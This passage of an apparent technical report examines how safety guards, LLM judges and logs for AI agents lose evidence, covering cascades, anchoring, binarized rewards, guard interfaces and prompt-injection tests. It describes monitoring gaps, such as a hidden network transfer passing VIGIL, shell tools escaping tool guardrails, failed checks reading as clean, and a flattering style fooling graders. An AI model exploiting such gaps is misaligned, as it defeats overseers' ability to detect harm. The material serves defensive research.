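Baheri and Wei built several filters for their test file system from the same 4,000 logged runs, in which a competent agent never caused harm. One filter treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it gave hazards missing from the logs a probability of zero, calculated zero risk and forbade nothing. An agent trying to cause harm then succeeded every time.

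Baheri and Wei's own filter assumes that an action never tried in a given state could have any of its possible outcomes. With this filter, the hostile agent never caused harm, and only 4.2% of the 96 combinations of state and action were forbidden. A cruder rule that was also safe forbade any combination seen fewer than ten times, which ruled out 80.2%. Unlike the cruder rule, the filter uses a list of each action's possible outcomes. Including outcomes that never happen only makes the filter more cautious, but the guarantee is lost if the list omits one that can happen.

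VIGIL does the opposite with missing information, treating any event absent from the record as not having happened. Li and colleagues state that this requires a complete record. If a script sends data over the network and the record shows only that the script ran, VIGIL will classify the agent as having obeyed a ban on network access. A sound guard would have to treat an unexamined script as able to do anything within its permissions. That would catch the hidden transfer but also block many harmless scripts.

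Finer cells reduce false alarms but take more computation, and Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer quantify this trade-off with a result from the theory of data compression. With $N$ cells and a system whose state has $m$ dimensions, the average squared distance $D$ between the model's paths and the real ones satisfies a bound of the form

$$D \ge c\,N^{-2/m},$$

where $c$ depends on the system. When the bound is tight, halving the typical distance takes $2^m$ times as many cells. That is 8 times as many in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. Engineers can limit the growth by splitting only the cells that cause a false alarm.

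Each added yes-or-no fact also doubles the number of combinations. With six action types, four facts give 96 combinations and ten give 6,144. A guard that has to learn from logs what happens in each combination needs more data as well as more computation. In another of Baheri and Wei's tests, the logs contained enough data to check 160 combinations for dependence on the previous state. When the researchers added the previous action, the logs didn't contain enough data to check any.

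### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

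The two failures were connected. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system used an object's class to estimate where it was likely to go. The system kept changing Herzberg's class between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and it assigned no goal to objects classed as "other". Each change of class also reset the tracking history, according to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash published by DeepLearning.AI. The system still detected her position, but it no longer used her earlier positions to predict where she was going.

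| Time before impact | How the system represented her | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | newly detected object | began tracking |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s | class changed several times | discarded the history at each change |
| 1.5 s | unmoving object, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | moving bicycle on a collision course | abandoned the plan |
| 0.2 s | collision imminent | alerted the operator that it was slowing down |

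An example with invented distances shows why the history mattered. Suppose an object is 6.0 metres from the car's lane and, one second later, 4.6 metres away. It is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and at that speed will reach the lane in about 3.3 seconds, whatever kind of object it is. If the system discards the earlier position because the object's class has changed, it has only one position left and can't calculate a speed. If it then assumes the object is standing still, it predicts that the object will never reach the lane.

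Uncertainty about the class hid Herzberg's movement only because the design tied the tracking history to the class. Better classification might also have helped, but no available class fully described what she was doing. The design made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports.

The delay left very little room to respond. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds but only about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds.

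The lost history was one of several problems. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. She was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each test car from two to one. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

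The braking design was a separate problem. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so the system did not brake hard even after it detected that a collision was likely. Preserving the history could have given an earlier warning, but the system still would not have braked hard.

Arizona state authorities had collected no information from companies to monitor the safety of their tests, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber's test vehicles had already been in 37 other crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode, most of them minor.

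Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had made extensive changes to the system by then, so this claim doesn't show how much difference the tracking history alone would have made.

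## Later stages that see only earlier verdicts

The result of one safety decision often becomes an input to another. A second reviewer may see that the first one allowed a command, a training process may reward a model for each "pass" from a judge, and an engineer may revise a guard's rules after reading its log. When only verdicts reach these later stages, even many of them may contain very little evidence.

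### How a chain of reviewers settles on the wrong verdict

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses people who decide one after another, each seeing the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Its examples include farmers adopting a new seed, but the same analysis applies to reviewers who block or allow a command.

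Suppose a command is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and a wrong block is as bad as a wrong approval. Each reviewer receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each also sees all earlier verdicts and gives the verdict more likely to be right, flipping a coin to break ties.

1. The first reviewer has only a signal, and follows it.
2. The second reviewer can infer the first signal from the first verdict. If the second signal agrees with it, the second verdict is the same. If not, the two signals cancel out and the reviewer flips a coin.
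3. If the first two verdicts agree, the third reviewer repeats them, whatever the third signal is. If they differ, they cancel out, and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first.

At step 3, if the first two verdicts are both "block", blocking is the better choice even when the third reviewer's own signal is "harmless". The first verdict multiplies the odds of harm by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The second is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin flip. After a first "block", the second reviewer blocks 85% of the time if the command is harmful and 65% of the time if it is harmless, so its verdict multiplies the odds by only 1.31. Together the two verdicts put the odds of harm at about 3 to 1. A "harmless" signal from the third reviewer still leaves a 57% chance of harm.

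The third verdict therefore carries no information about the third signal. The fourth reviewer has no more information than the third had and also blocks, as does every later reviewer. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an *informational cascade*.

Let $p$ be the accuracy of each signal. After two reviewers, the chain has locked onto the wrong verdict with probability $(2-p)(1-p)/2$, which is 19.5% here. It is still undecided with probability $p(1-p)$, or 21%, and then the process starts again. The chance that it eventually locks onto the wrong verdict is

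$$\frac{(2-p)(1-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)} = \frac{0.39}{1.58} \approx 24.7\%.$$

The table compares the last reviewer in such a chain with one who sees every signal and follows the majority.

| Number of reviewers | Error of the last reviewer, seeing earlier verdicts | Error of the last reviewer, seeing all signals |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 25.8% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 24.9% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 24.7% | 7.8% |
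| 21 | 24.7% | 2.6% |

Even an endless chain is only about five percentage points better than one reviewer alone. After a hundred "block" verdicts in a row, the odds of harm are still only about 3 to 1.

The exact figure depends on the assumption that a tied reviewer flips a coin. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) uses a model in which a tied reviewer follows their own signal. The second verdict is then as informative as the first, and with the same signals the long-run error falls to about 16%, but it still doesn't approach zero as the chain grows. The small number of possible verdicts matters more than the rule for ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right choice when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, since a finely graded choice reveals more of the evidence behind it.

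Because a cascade is based on so little evidence, a small amount of new evidence can overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when signals are right 75% of the time, 81% of chains are in the correct cascade by the thousandth person. This rises to 86% if, on average, one extra signal becomes visible to everyone along the way, and to 98% with ten. But a noisy public signal released before the first decision can leave some people worse off, because it reduces what they can learn from earlier choices.

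The order of the reviewers also matters. If the most accurate one goes first, the others copy its verdict and ignore their own signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the reverse order may be better, because a more accurate reviewer near the end can break a mistaken cascade. They doubt that people would adopt this order spontaneously, but the designer of a software pipeline can choose it.

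### How automated reviewers differ from the model

A chain of automated reviewers usually has the fixed order and small set of verdicts that the model assumes, but the model's other assumptions often fail. A later reviewer can often read the original command, so its own evidence may be strong enough to overrule earlier verdicts. Reviewers built on the same language model also tend to make the same mistakes, so pooling their evidence would help less than the table suggests, and a cascade would waste less of it.

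Many safety pipelines stop at the first "block", so later reviewers see only commands that everyone before them allowed. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a paper is submitted to one journal after another until one accepts it. If the referees know about earlier rejections, the only possible cascade is one of rejection, whereas in these safety pipelines it is one of approval.

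Harm is also usually rare, and the two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. Suppose 1% of commands are harmful and blocking is worthwhile only when the chance of harm exceeds 10%. One alarming signal that is 70% accurate raises that chance to only 2.3%, so even the first reviewer allows every command. Later reviewers then learn nothing about the signals from the verdicts, even when several alarming signals together would justify a block, as in the earlier example of three weak warnings.

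The model also assumes that everyone weighs the evidence correctly. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports that laboratory experiments since Anderson and Holt first documented cascades in 1997 have found that people tend to give their own signals too much weight. As a result, they copy less, and their choices reveal more to the people after them. Language models can fail in another way. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) simulated an experiment in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product. Some models in the early positions did not make the choices that later consumers were supposed to learn from.

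### Experiments with language models that see earlier verdicts

The evidence so far suggests that language models often copy others too much. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 13 models to recommend unfamiliar songs. Each agent picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had.

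Seeing these counts shifted the agents' choices away from those the same model made without seeing counts, and parallel groups ended up with different favourites. When the songs were in random order, the shift was about nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people. For 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. More capable models followed the crowd less.

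The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to different songs and the measure was downloads. Judging a song also has no correct answer, unlike most safety decisions. But the counts influenced both which songs the agents read and how they judged them. Something similar could happen in a safety review if earlier verdicts determine which cases get a closer look.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to a safety review. GPT-4.1 checked messaging campaigns for compliance in 441 samples that people had labelled. A weaker classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the campaigns afresh, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the earlier label and a note that this was a repeat attempt. For the remaining samples, the prompt included a wrong label chosen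 at random. GPT-4.1 switched to that label on 17 of the 167 samples it had judged correctly without a label.

Every label in these tests was wrong, so the tests measure the harm from trusting earlier verdicts but not the benefit. The weaker classifier chose the right one of three labels about half the time, so giving its verdicts some weight could be sensible. The effect may also be smaller for code. When the researchers showed eight models low earlier scores, their average score fell by about 0.3 points out of 5 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews.

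A model relies more on an earlier result when it can't understand the other evidence. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, studied a pipeline for finding illicit Bitcoin transactions, in which a detector scores each transaction and a language model then judges it. They changed the score from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept everything else the same. On real transactions, which the dataset describes only with anonymous numerical features, all four models they tested changed their verdict every time. On written cases with readable facts, the change raised the share of "flag" verdicts by 96 percentage points for the small model that the pipeline used, but by only 15 points for a much larger one.

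The pipeline's instructions told the judge to match its verdict to a risk level derived from the score, so the judge was partly following instructions. With neutral instructions, the effect on the readable cases fell to 10 points or less for every model except the small one. Hiding the score didn't make the judge independent, because another agent had already used it while gathering the evidence. Details such as the number of wallets the agent had looked up still revealed whether the score was high.

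Verdicts on past cases can influence a decision too. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written policy, a borderline request (for a refund, for example) and three similar past cases. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 30 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of policies.

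Past cases still influenced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash after their recorded decisions were removed. It approved the new request 26 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because a borderline request looks weak next to clearly valid ones. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests and used past cases that were nearly identical to them. When the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, changing their recorded decisions had an effect of only 9 points.

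Warning the model gives mixed results. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier results, the wrong labels no longer lowered its accuracy on the compliance task, but the same warning did not reduce their effect on a task that required a numerical score. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that could consult an incomplete record as well as the texts they were checking. Judges that relied on the record missed problems. When warned that the record was incomplete, some of them found most of these problems again, but their false alarms also returned to about the level seen without the record. These judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two in each case.

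### Training on pass or fail

Verdicts can also shape a model during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge assesses them, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn higher rewards more likely. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, examines the effect of reducing the judge's assessment on each criterion to pass or fail.

Cole treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score $S$ with a pass mark $\tau$. A *stretch* moves every score away from the pass mark, or towards it, in proportion to its distance:

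$$S' = \tau + d\,(S-\tau), \qquad d > 0.$$

No score crosses the pass mark, so no verdict changes. The table shows an invented example with a pass mark of 70 and $d = 1.5$. The three-grade scale adds a second cut-off at 50, between "not met" and "partly met".

| Score before | Score after | Pass or fail, before and after | Three grades, before | Three grades, after |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85 | pass | fully met | fully met |
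| 64 | 61 | fail | partly met | partly met |
| 55 | 47.5 | fail | partly met | not met |

The failures have become worse, but a training process that rewards only passes still gives the same rewards. Collecting more verdicts or checking how often answers pass several criteria together doesn't reveal the change either.

A third grade can reveal it. Suppose the scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10. With a pass mark of 70, 15.9% of answers pass. After the stretch, the mean is 55 and the standard deviation is 15, and 15.9% still pass. The share graded "partly met" falls from 68% to 47%, however. A normal distribution has two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation, and the pass rate supplies only one equation. A second cut-off supplies another. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points of the standard normal distribution that match the shares of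 answers below the two cut-offs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_2-z_1}.$$

This gives 10 before the stretch and 15 after it. Cole proves that three grades per criterion are enough to rule out every hidden stretch when the scores on all criteria are jointly normal and the cut-offs stay fixed. Without normality, a third grade still reveals some changes, but movements within a grade can remain hidden. In Cole's data, the cut-offs also drifted by more than chance would explain.

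Cole tested this on answers to MATH and SciBench, two collections of maths and science problems. One language-model judge graded the answers on seven criteria, which gave 14 combinations of criterion and collection. For each one, Cole fitted the normal model and calculated the effect of stretching that criterion's scores by a factor of 1.5. The pass-or-fail results never changed, which is mathematically guaranteed, but the results with three grades changed in all 14 cases. Given 1,024 answers, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the change at least 96.5% of the time.

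That figure is an upper limit, because the test uses the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which a real monitor would have to estimate. The calculation also assumes independent answers. The 1,024 answers at each step of Cole's training runs were 16 answers to each of 64 problems, and answers to the same problem are probably related.

Cole also modelled ordinary improvement as a change in one underlying quality affecting all the criteria. This roughly fitted MATH and SciBench. On HealthBench, a collection of health questions, it predicted the grades during training worse than assuming no change, perhaps because medical tasks are too varied to share one quality.

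It isn't clear how often training produces hidden changes by itself. Cole ran ten training runs that rewarded good presentation and penalised sound reasoning, and all ten departed from the model of ordinary improvement in ways that showed in the grades. Four searches for a naturally occurring change that was exactly invisible found none, so the only invisible changes in the study were those Cole constructed.

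Using more grades doesn't help if a model learns a flattering style that raises its score on each criterion by as much as a real improvement would, because even the exact scores are then the same in both cases. Cole constructed two sets of results with identical three-grade tables but predicted accuracies that differed by 18 percentage points. Telling the two sets apart would require outside evidence, such as an answer key.

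### Records that leave out how a decision was made

People who read logs and reports face the same problem as a reviewer later in a chain. Langfuse, a platform for monitoring applications built on language models, has its own agent. A person must approve some of the agent's tool calls, while a policy approves others automatically. Langfuse originally did not record whether a person or the policy had approved a call. If an approved call did damage, an investigator could not tell whether a person had misjudged it or the policy was too permissive, and these problems need different remedies.

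Pull request 16372, which shipped in version 4.18.0, added the source of the approval to each call's record. The source can be a person, an authorisation given in the conversation or a policy that approves the call automatically.

The security scanner retire.js had a similar gap. It downloads a database of known vulnerabilities and checks software for JavaScript libraries that have them. The `--insecure` option turns off the certificate check that confirms the database comes from the right server. An attacker who intercepted the download could then remove a vulnerability from the database, and the scan would miss it. The scanner's JSON and CycloneDX reports (two formats that other programs can read) did not mention the option, so a scan with the check and one without it could produce identical reports. After the problem was reported in issue 615, version 5.5.0 fixed part of it and version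 5.6.0 fixed the rest.

Neither project changed what its software allows. Langfuse still approves the same calls automatically, and retire.js still lets users turn off the certificate check. The retire.js maintainer added the information to the reports but not to the on-screen text, since the person who chose the option already knows about it, while someone who receives the report later may not.

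An explanation attached to a verdict doesn't necessarily identify the cause either. In the Bitcoin pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues studied, the judge writes a justification that cites regulations. A separate check cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses don't support it. A fixed rule then flags any transaction linked to a wallet with a risk score of at least 0.90, whatever the judge decided. The researchers reran cases with different components switched off and attributed about 94% of the flagging to the fixed rule. An engineer who read the justifications might improve the judge and barely change which transactions the pipeline flagged.

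The final flags also hid a serious fault. When the judge's prompt was too long for the space available, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of 120 cases. The researchers' figures imply that the pipeline still flagged about 58% of the cases, compared with 59% when the judge worked.

Chaughule and colleagues found another hidden fault in RiskTagger, which uses a language model to grade how suspicious Ethereum addresses are. RiskTagger's code converts every grade of suspicion into the same final label. When the researchers reran identical inputs with a small substitute model, the grade changed for 21 of 40 addresses, but the final label changed for at most one address in each group of 20. Anyone who saw only a log of the labels would therefore think the model's grading was consistent.

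### Learning from a log of actions

Suppose an engineer wants to improve the guard with rules A (recursive deletes inside the project folder) and B (those outside it). The log contains 1,000 entries that read "destructive shell command, allowed", and 78 of these commands caused harm. Even if the engineer knows that rule A produces 90% of matches, the log gives only one equation for the two rules' harm rates, $a$ and $b$:

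$$0.9a + 0.1b = 0.078.$$

The log is consistent with rates of 2% for rule A and 60% for rule B, but also with 7.8% for both. In the first case, the engineer should block rule B's matches. In the second, both rates are below the 10% at which blocking becomes worthwhile, so the guard should keep allowing everything. A longer log would make the 7.8% estimate more precise but still wouldn't show each rule's rate.

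Recording the rule solves this only for commands that run. Once the guard blocks every command that matches rule B, the log is consistent with anywhere from 0% to 100% of them being harmful. If a team trains a new classifier on this log and counts every blocked command as harmful, the classifier learns to repeat the rule's mistakes. If the team leaves out the blocked commands, only 2% of the remaining deletions are harmful, and the classifier may learn that deletions are safe.

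User overrides reveal the outcomes of some blocked commands, but these commands are not representative of all those blocked. Suppose the guard blocks 100 commands, of which 60 are harmful. Users recognise most of the harmless ones and override the block for 35 of them, along with 5 harmful ones. Of the 40 commands that run, 12.5% cause harm, far below the 60% rate among all blocked commands.

The engineer can avoid this bias by testing a random sample of blocked commands in an isolated copy of the system. If 30 out of 50 sampled matches of rule B turn out to be harmful, the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. Even the low end is far above the 10% threshold, so the engineer can keep the block. If the log doesn't record which rule fired, the engineer can't draw a sample for rule B.

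## Ways to keep the detail

When the detector has already found the detail that a later decision needs, the pipeline only has to avoid discarding it.

### A record that travels with the action

A pipeline can keep the detector's full result attached to the abstract action. The policy can still look up its response by action type, so it stays as short as before, and any stage that needs more detail can read the full result. The table shows a possible record for rule B's match on `rm -rf ~/photos`, with invented names and versions.

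| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract action | destructive shell command | looking up the response |
| Detector and version | shell-guard 2.3, run on 6 October 2026 | tracing a change in results to a change in the detector |
| Whether the check ran | completed, read the whole command | telling a clean result from a failed or partial check |
| Rule identifier | B: recursive delete outside the project | measuring each rule's harm rate |
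| Score | 0.94 | ranking cases and moving the cut-off |
| Label | file deletion | sending the case to a suitable reviewer |
| Evidence location | characters 8 to 15, which resolve to `/home/dana/photos` | checking what the rule reacted to |
| Policy applied | deletion policy 14: block above 10% | separating a bad rule from a bad policy |
| Response | block | comparing the response with the outcome |
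| Approved by | nobody | separating human misjudgement from a permissive policy |

Some current software keeps parts of this record. AgentTrust's report lists the matched rules with their evidence, and Langfuse records whether a person or a policy approved a call.

The evidence location can go out of date, as the line numbers did in Althoubi's editing tests. Storing a *hash* (a short code that changes if the text does) of the examined text lets a later reader check whether the location still points to the same words.

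Keeping the score, the policy and the response in separate fields lets an engineer test a new policy on old cases. For example, an engineer considering a cut-off of 5% can apply it to last month's records and count the responses that would change. That count doesn't show whether the new responses would be better, which depends on what the commands would have done.

### What guard interfaces return

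The guard's output limits how much of this record a developer can fill in. OpenAI and Amazon Web Services both document interfaces that return a short verdict at the top and more detail underneath.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a guardrail is a function that returns `tripwireTriggered`, which is true or false, and `outputInfo`, which can hold whatever the developer puts there. If `tripwireTriggered` is true, the SDK stops the run. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a small agent checks whether a customer wants help with maths homework. The guardrail puts the agent's yes-or-no answer and reasoning in `outputInfo`, but the sample code that handles the block prints only "Guardrail blocked the request." A developer who copies this code gets a log without the reasoning or the guardrail's name.

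In the guide's sample code for human approval, an agent asks to cancel order 123, the run pauses, and the code prints the tool name, `cancel_order`, but not the order number. A reviewer who saw only that line couldn't tell which order the agent wanted to cancel. For security work, the guide recommends showing the reviewer the exact proposed action and recording both the decision and the outcome.

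The absence of an alarm can also mean that no guardrail ran. In the SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool guardrails cover functions that the developer defines but, according to OpenAI, not the built-in shell, computer and patch tools. An agent that deletes files through the built-in shell therefore never sets off a tool guardrail.

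OpenAI's documentation says that, as of October 2025, its Guardrails library returned `tripwire_triggered=False` by default when a check could not run, for example because the configuration named an invalid model. It returned the same value for a clean input. In strict mode, the library raised an error when a check could not run. The TypeScript version has an `executionFailed` field that marks such failures, but a caller who checks only the tripwire value will miss them.

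The ApplyGuardrail function in Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's safety checks for language models, returns a top-level `action`. AWS's *apply_guardrail* lists two possible values, `NONE` and `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`. The second value has to cover both masking a phone number while letting the rest of a message through and blocking the message outright, although those two cases often call for different next steps.

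The `assessments` section of the guardrail's response gives the type of each content filter with a confidence level from none to high, and the words or pattern that matched. For checks on whether an answer is faithful to its source, it gives a numerical score and the threshold. It also shows how many characters the guardrail examined out of the total, so a caller can spot a partial check. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* lists the guardrail's identifier and version among the details. The response has no field for a person's approval, so the application has to record it.

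In June 2026, AWS introduced InvokeGuardrailChecks, an interface that detects problems but never blocks anything (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). Each check returns a score between 0 and 1, and the caller's own code decides whether to block, retry or ask a person (AWS, *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*). The caller can still lose the detail by immediately reducing the score to yes or no. Because the interface doesn't require a guardrail identifier or version, the application also has to record which thresholds it used, or nobody will be able to reconstruct the decision later.

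| Interface | Top-level verdict | What the verdict alone preserves | What the caller can find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | tripwire, true or false | whether the guardrail fired | anything the developer put in `outputInfo` |
| OpenAI Guardrails library (2025) | tripwire, true or false | whether a check fired, but not whether it ran | failure flag, error, checked text |
| Bedrock ApplyGuardrail | none or intervened | whether the guardrail intervened | filter, match, confidence or score, version, coverage |
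| Bedrock InvokeGuardrailChecks | none | nothing, as there is no verdict | a score for each check |

### A score for each rule, with the response left to code

A guard can also keep findings separate by scoring each rule on its own and using ordinary program code to select the response. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) describes a policy engine that works this way. Beno works at Agent Approve, whose product uses the engine, so he has a commercial interest in the results.

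When an agent proposes a tool call, the engine sends the call and its working directory to a *decision model*, with a yes-or-no question for each rule. The model returns a probability for every question in a single pass and writes no text. The questions are factual, such as whether the action permanently deletes data. The instructions tell the model not to choose between allowing, asking and denying, and to treat a destructive operation as destructive even if the user has permitted it. Policy code then compares the probabilities with a cut-off and combines the responses attached to the matching rules.

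Recording separate scores keeps the danger of an action distinct from whether the user consented to it. In Anthropic's tests, when the classifier failed to flag a dangerous action, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed. If a system with separate scores made that mistake, its log would still contain a high score for deletion, and an engineer would know to check the consent step.

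Beno tested 22 decision models and two general-purpose models on synthetic tool calls. GPT-6 wrote 2,643 calls and labelled them against 28 rules, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing the first labels. The main results come from 1,108 of these calls, which Beno kept sealed until testing began. One version of the rules gave only a one-sentence definition of each rule, and the other added examples of what the rule covers and what it doesn't.

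With the decision model Jev 1.14, the added examples raised recall from 89.3% to 98.2%. The share of harmless actions that set off at least one rule fell from 30.6% (77 of 252) to 4.8% (12 of 252). Among 60 harmless actions from newly written scenarios, the number that set off at least one rule fell from 15 to 4.

The fall from 30.6% to 4.8% came from clearer rule texts. The engine scored each rule separately in both versions, so the figures don't measure the benefit of keeping scores. Measuring that would require a comparison with an engine that merges the findings before the policy code receives them. Beno also used a cut-off of 0.5 for every rule, so the headline results don't use the finer differences between scores.

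The study gives a measured example of false alarms accumulating across rules. With the short definitions, Jev 1.14 wrongly fired in 2.49% of the cases where a rule didn't apply, but each action was checked against 23 such rules. If the errors had been independent and equally common on all actions, they would have interrupted 44% of harmless actions. The actual figure was lower, so the errors must have clustered on the same actions or on actions that were hazardous in some other way.

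Separate scores don't help distinguish cases covered by the same rule. Beno's rule on permanent deletion deliberately covers `rm -rf` on any target, including `node_modules`, a folder of packages that a developer can download again. Both `rm -rf ./build` and `rm -rf ~/photos` should get a high score under this rule, which again conflates rules A and B. The 4.8% figure also excludes interruptions over such folders, because the study counts an action as harmless only if none of the 23 rules applies to it. Users of the engine can write their own rules, so they could add a question about whether the target is inside the project.

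Beno also found that cutting actions longer than 16 KiB (about 16,000 characters of plain English text) down to that length lowered recall on them by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of 21 models. Only 20 actions were that long, so the figures are rough, but they are a good reason to include in the result record how much of the input a detector read. When he sent identical requests two weeks apart, recall changed by 2.5 to 3.8 points for two models. A model's name may therefore not be enough to identify what produced a score, so the date is worth recording too.

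Scoring each rule separately can be fast and cheap. With the longer rule texts, Jev 1.14 answered all 27 questions in a median of 120 milliseconds, at 46 cents per thousand requests. Some providers charge for the action again with each question, which can make a large set of rules much more expensive.

The dataset is synthetic, and models wrote and settled its labels with little human checking. The labels follow the boundaries in the longer texts, so some of the "errors" under the short definitions may be reasonable readings of an unclear rule.

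### Giving the agent the findings

A guard's output often goes to the agent itself, which must decide how to respond to a block. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agent decides better when it receives the guard's findings.

TS-Guard is a language model that examines each tool call before it runs. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack, and how safe the call is on a three-level scale. In the TS-Flow method, the agent receives the analysis and all three judgments and can choose a different action. TS-Flow was compared with LlamaFirewall, a framework that ends the run when its guard detects a problem, with TS-Guard as the guard in both.

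Most of the tests involved *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in the user's request or in material that the agent reads. AgentDojo and ASB are collections of such tests. The table gives the results for an agent based on the model Qwen2.5-14B.

| Test | Measure | No guard | Stop the run | Return findings |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | attacks that succeeded | 17.6% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
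| | user tasks completed | 42.6% | 36.5% | 42.7% |
| ASB, attack in the request | attacks that succeeded | 95.3% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| | user tasks completed | 18.8% | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| ASB, attack in material read | attacks that succeeded | 86.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| | user tasks completed | 52.3% | 50.0% | 58.1% |

Returning the guard's findings to the agent let slightly more attacks succeed than stopping the run, but the agent completed more of the user's tasks in every test. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the findings, because the agent also gets a chance to continue. Even a bare "unsafe" might have helped it finish more tasks if it could try something else.

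A second experiment by Mou and colleagues separates the effect of the extra detail from the effect of letting the agent continue. The agent could continue in both conditions, but it received TS-Guard's full output in one and only the safety rating in the other. On the ASB tests with attacks in material the agent read, 26.0% of attacks succeeded with the rating alone and 7.0% with the full output. The agent completed 52.5% of user tasks with the rating alone and 58.1% with the full output. On AgentHarm, a collection of harmful requests, it refused 79.5% of requests with the rating alone and 95.5% with the full output.

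Without a guard, 86.5% of the ASB attacks succeeded, so the bare rating provided most of the protection. Adding the detail prevented about three quarters of the attacks that still succeeded with the rating alone. This is fairly direct evidence that a more detailed message from the same detector can improve later decisions, although it comes from one agent model. The agent received the analysis and the extra judgements together, so the result doesn't show which part of the output helped.

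The quality of the feedback depends on the detector that produces it. When Mou and colleagues replaced TS-Guard with another guard, Safiron, and returned its findings the same way, 69.8% of these ASB attacks succeeded. They also note that an agent sometimes fails to take the feedback into account.

### When the detector returns only a verdict

Some commercial guards return only a verdict, and their customers can't change that. The data processing inequality limits what anyone can learn from the verdict alone, but a caller who still has the input can examine it again.

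Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, use the input to estimate whether a verdict is right. Write $x$ for the input, $\hat{y}$ for the guard's verdict and $y$ for the correct answer. A second model estimates

$$c(x,\hat{y}) = P(y = \hat{y} \mid x, \hat{y}).$$

Estimating the probability that a guard's verdict is correct turns the verdict back into something like a score. If the guard returns "safe" and the estimate is 70%, the implied chance of harm is 30%.

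To prepare the second model, the researchers ran a guard on public datasets with known answers and noted which verdicts were wrong. They then trained models on these results or put examples of them in a prompt. They tested the approach on 13 datasets, each time reserving one for testing only, and used three guards with public weights in place of commercial ones.

| Guard | Verdicts that were right | Verdicts that the best second model judged correctly |
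|---|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

The guard has only two possible verdicts, so reversing each one that the second model judges wrong would raise the guard's accuracy to the figure in the last column. The second model is therefore acting as another detector. The best results came from GPT-5.4 with ten examples in its prompt, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's own assessment of the input. Having GPT-5.4 judge each input without the guard's verdict would show how much the verdict contributes.

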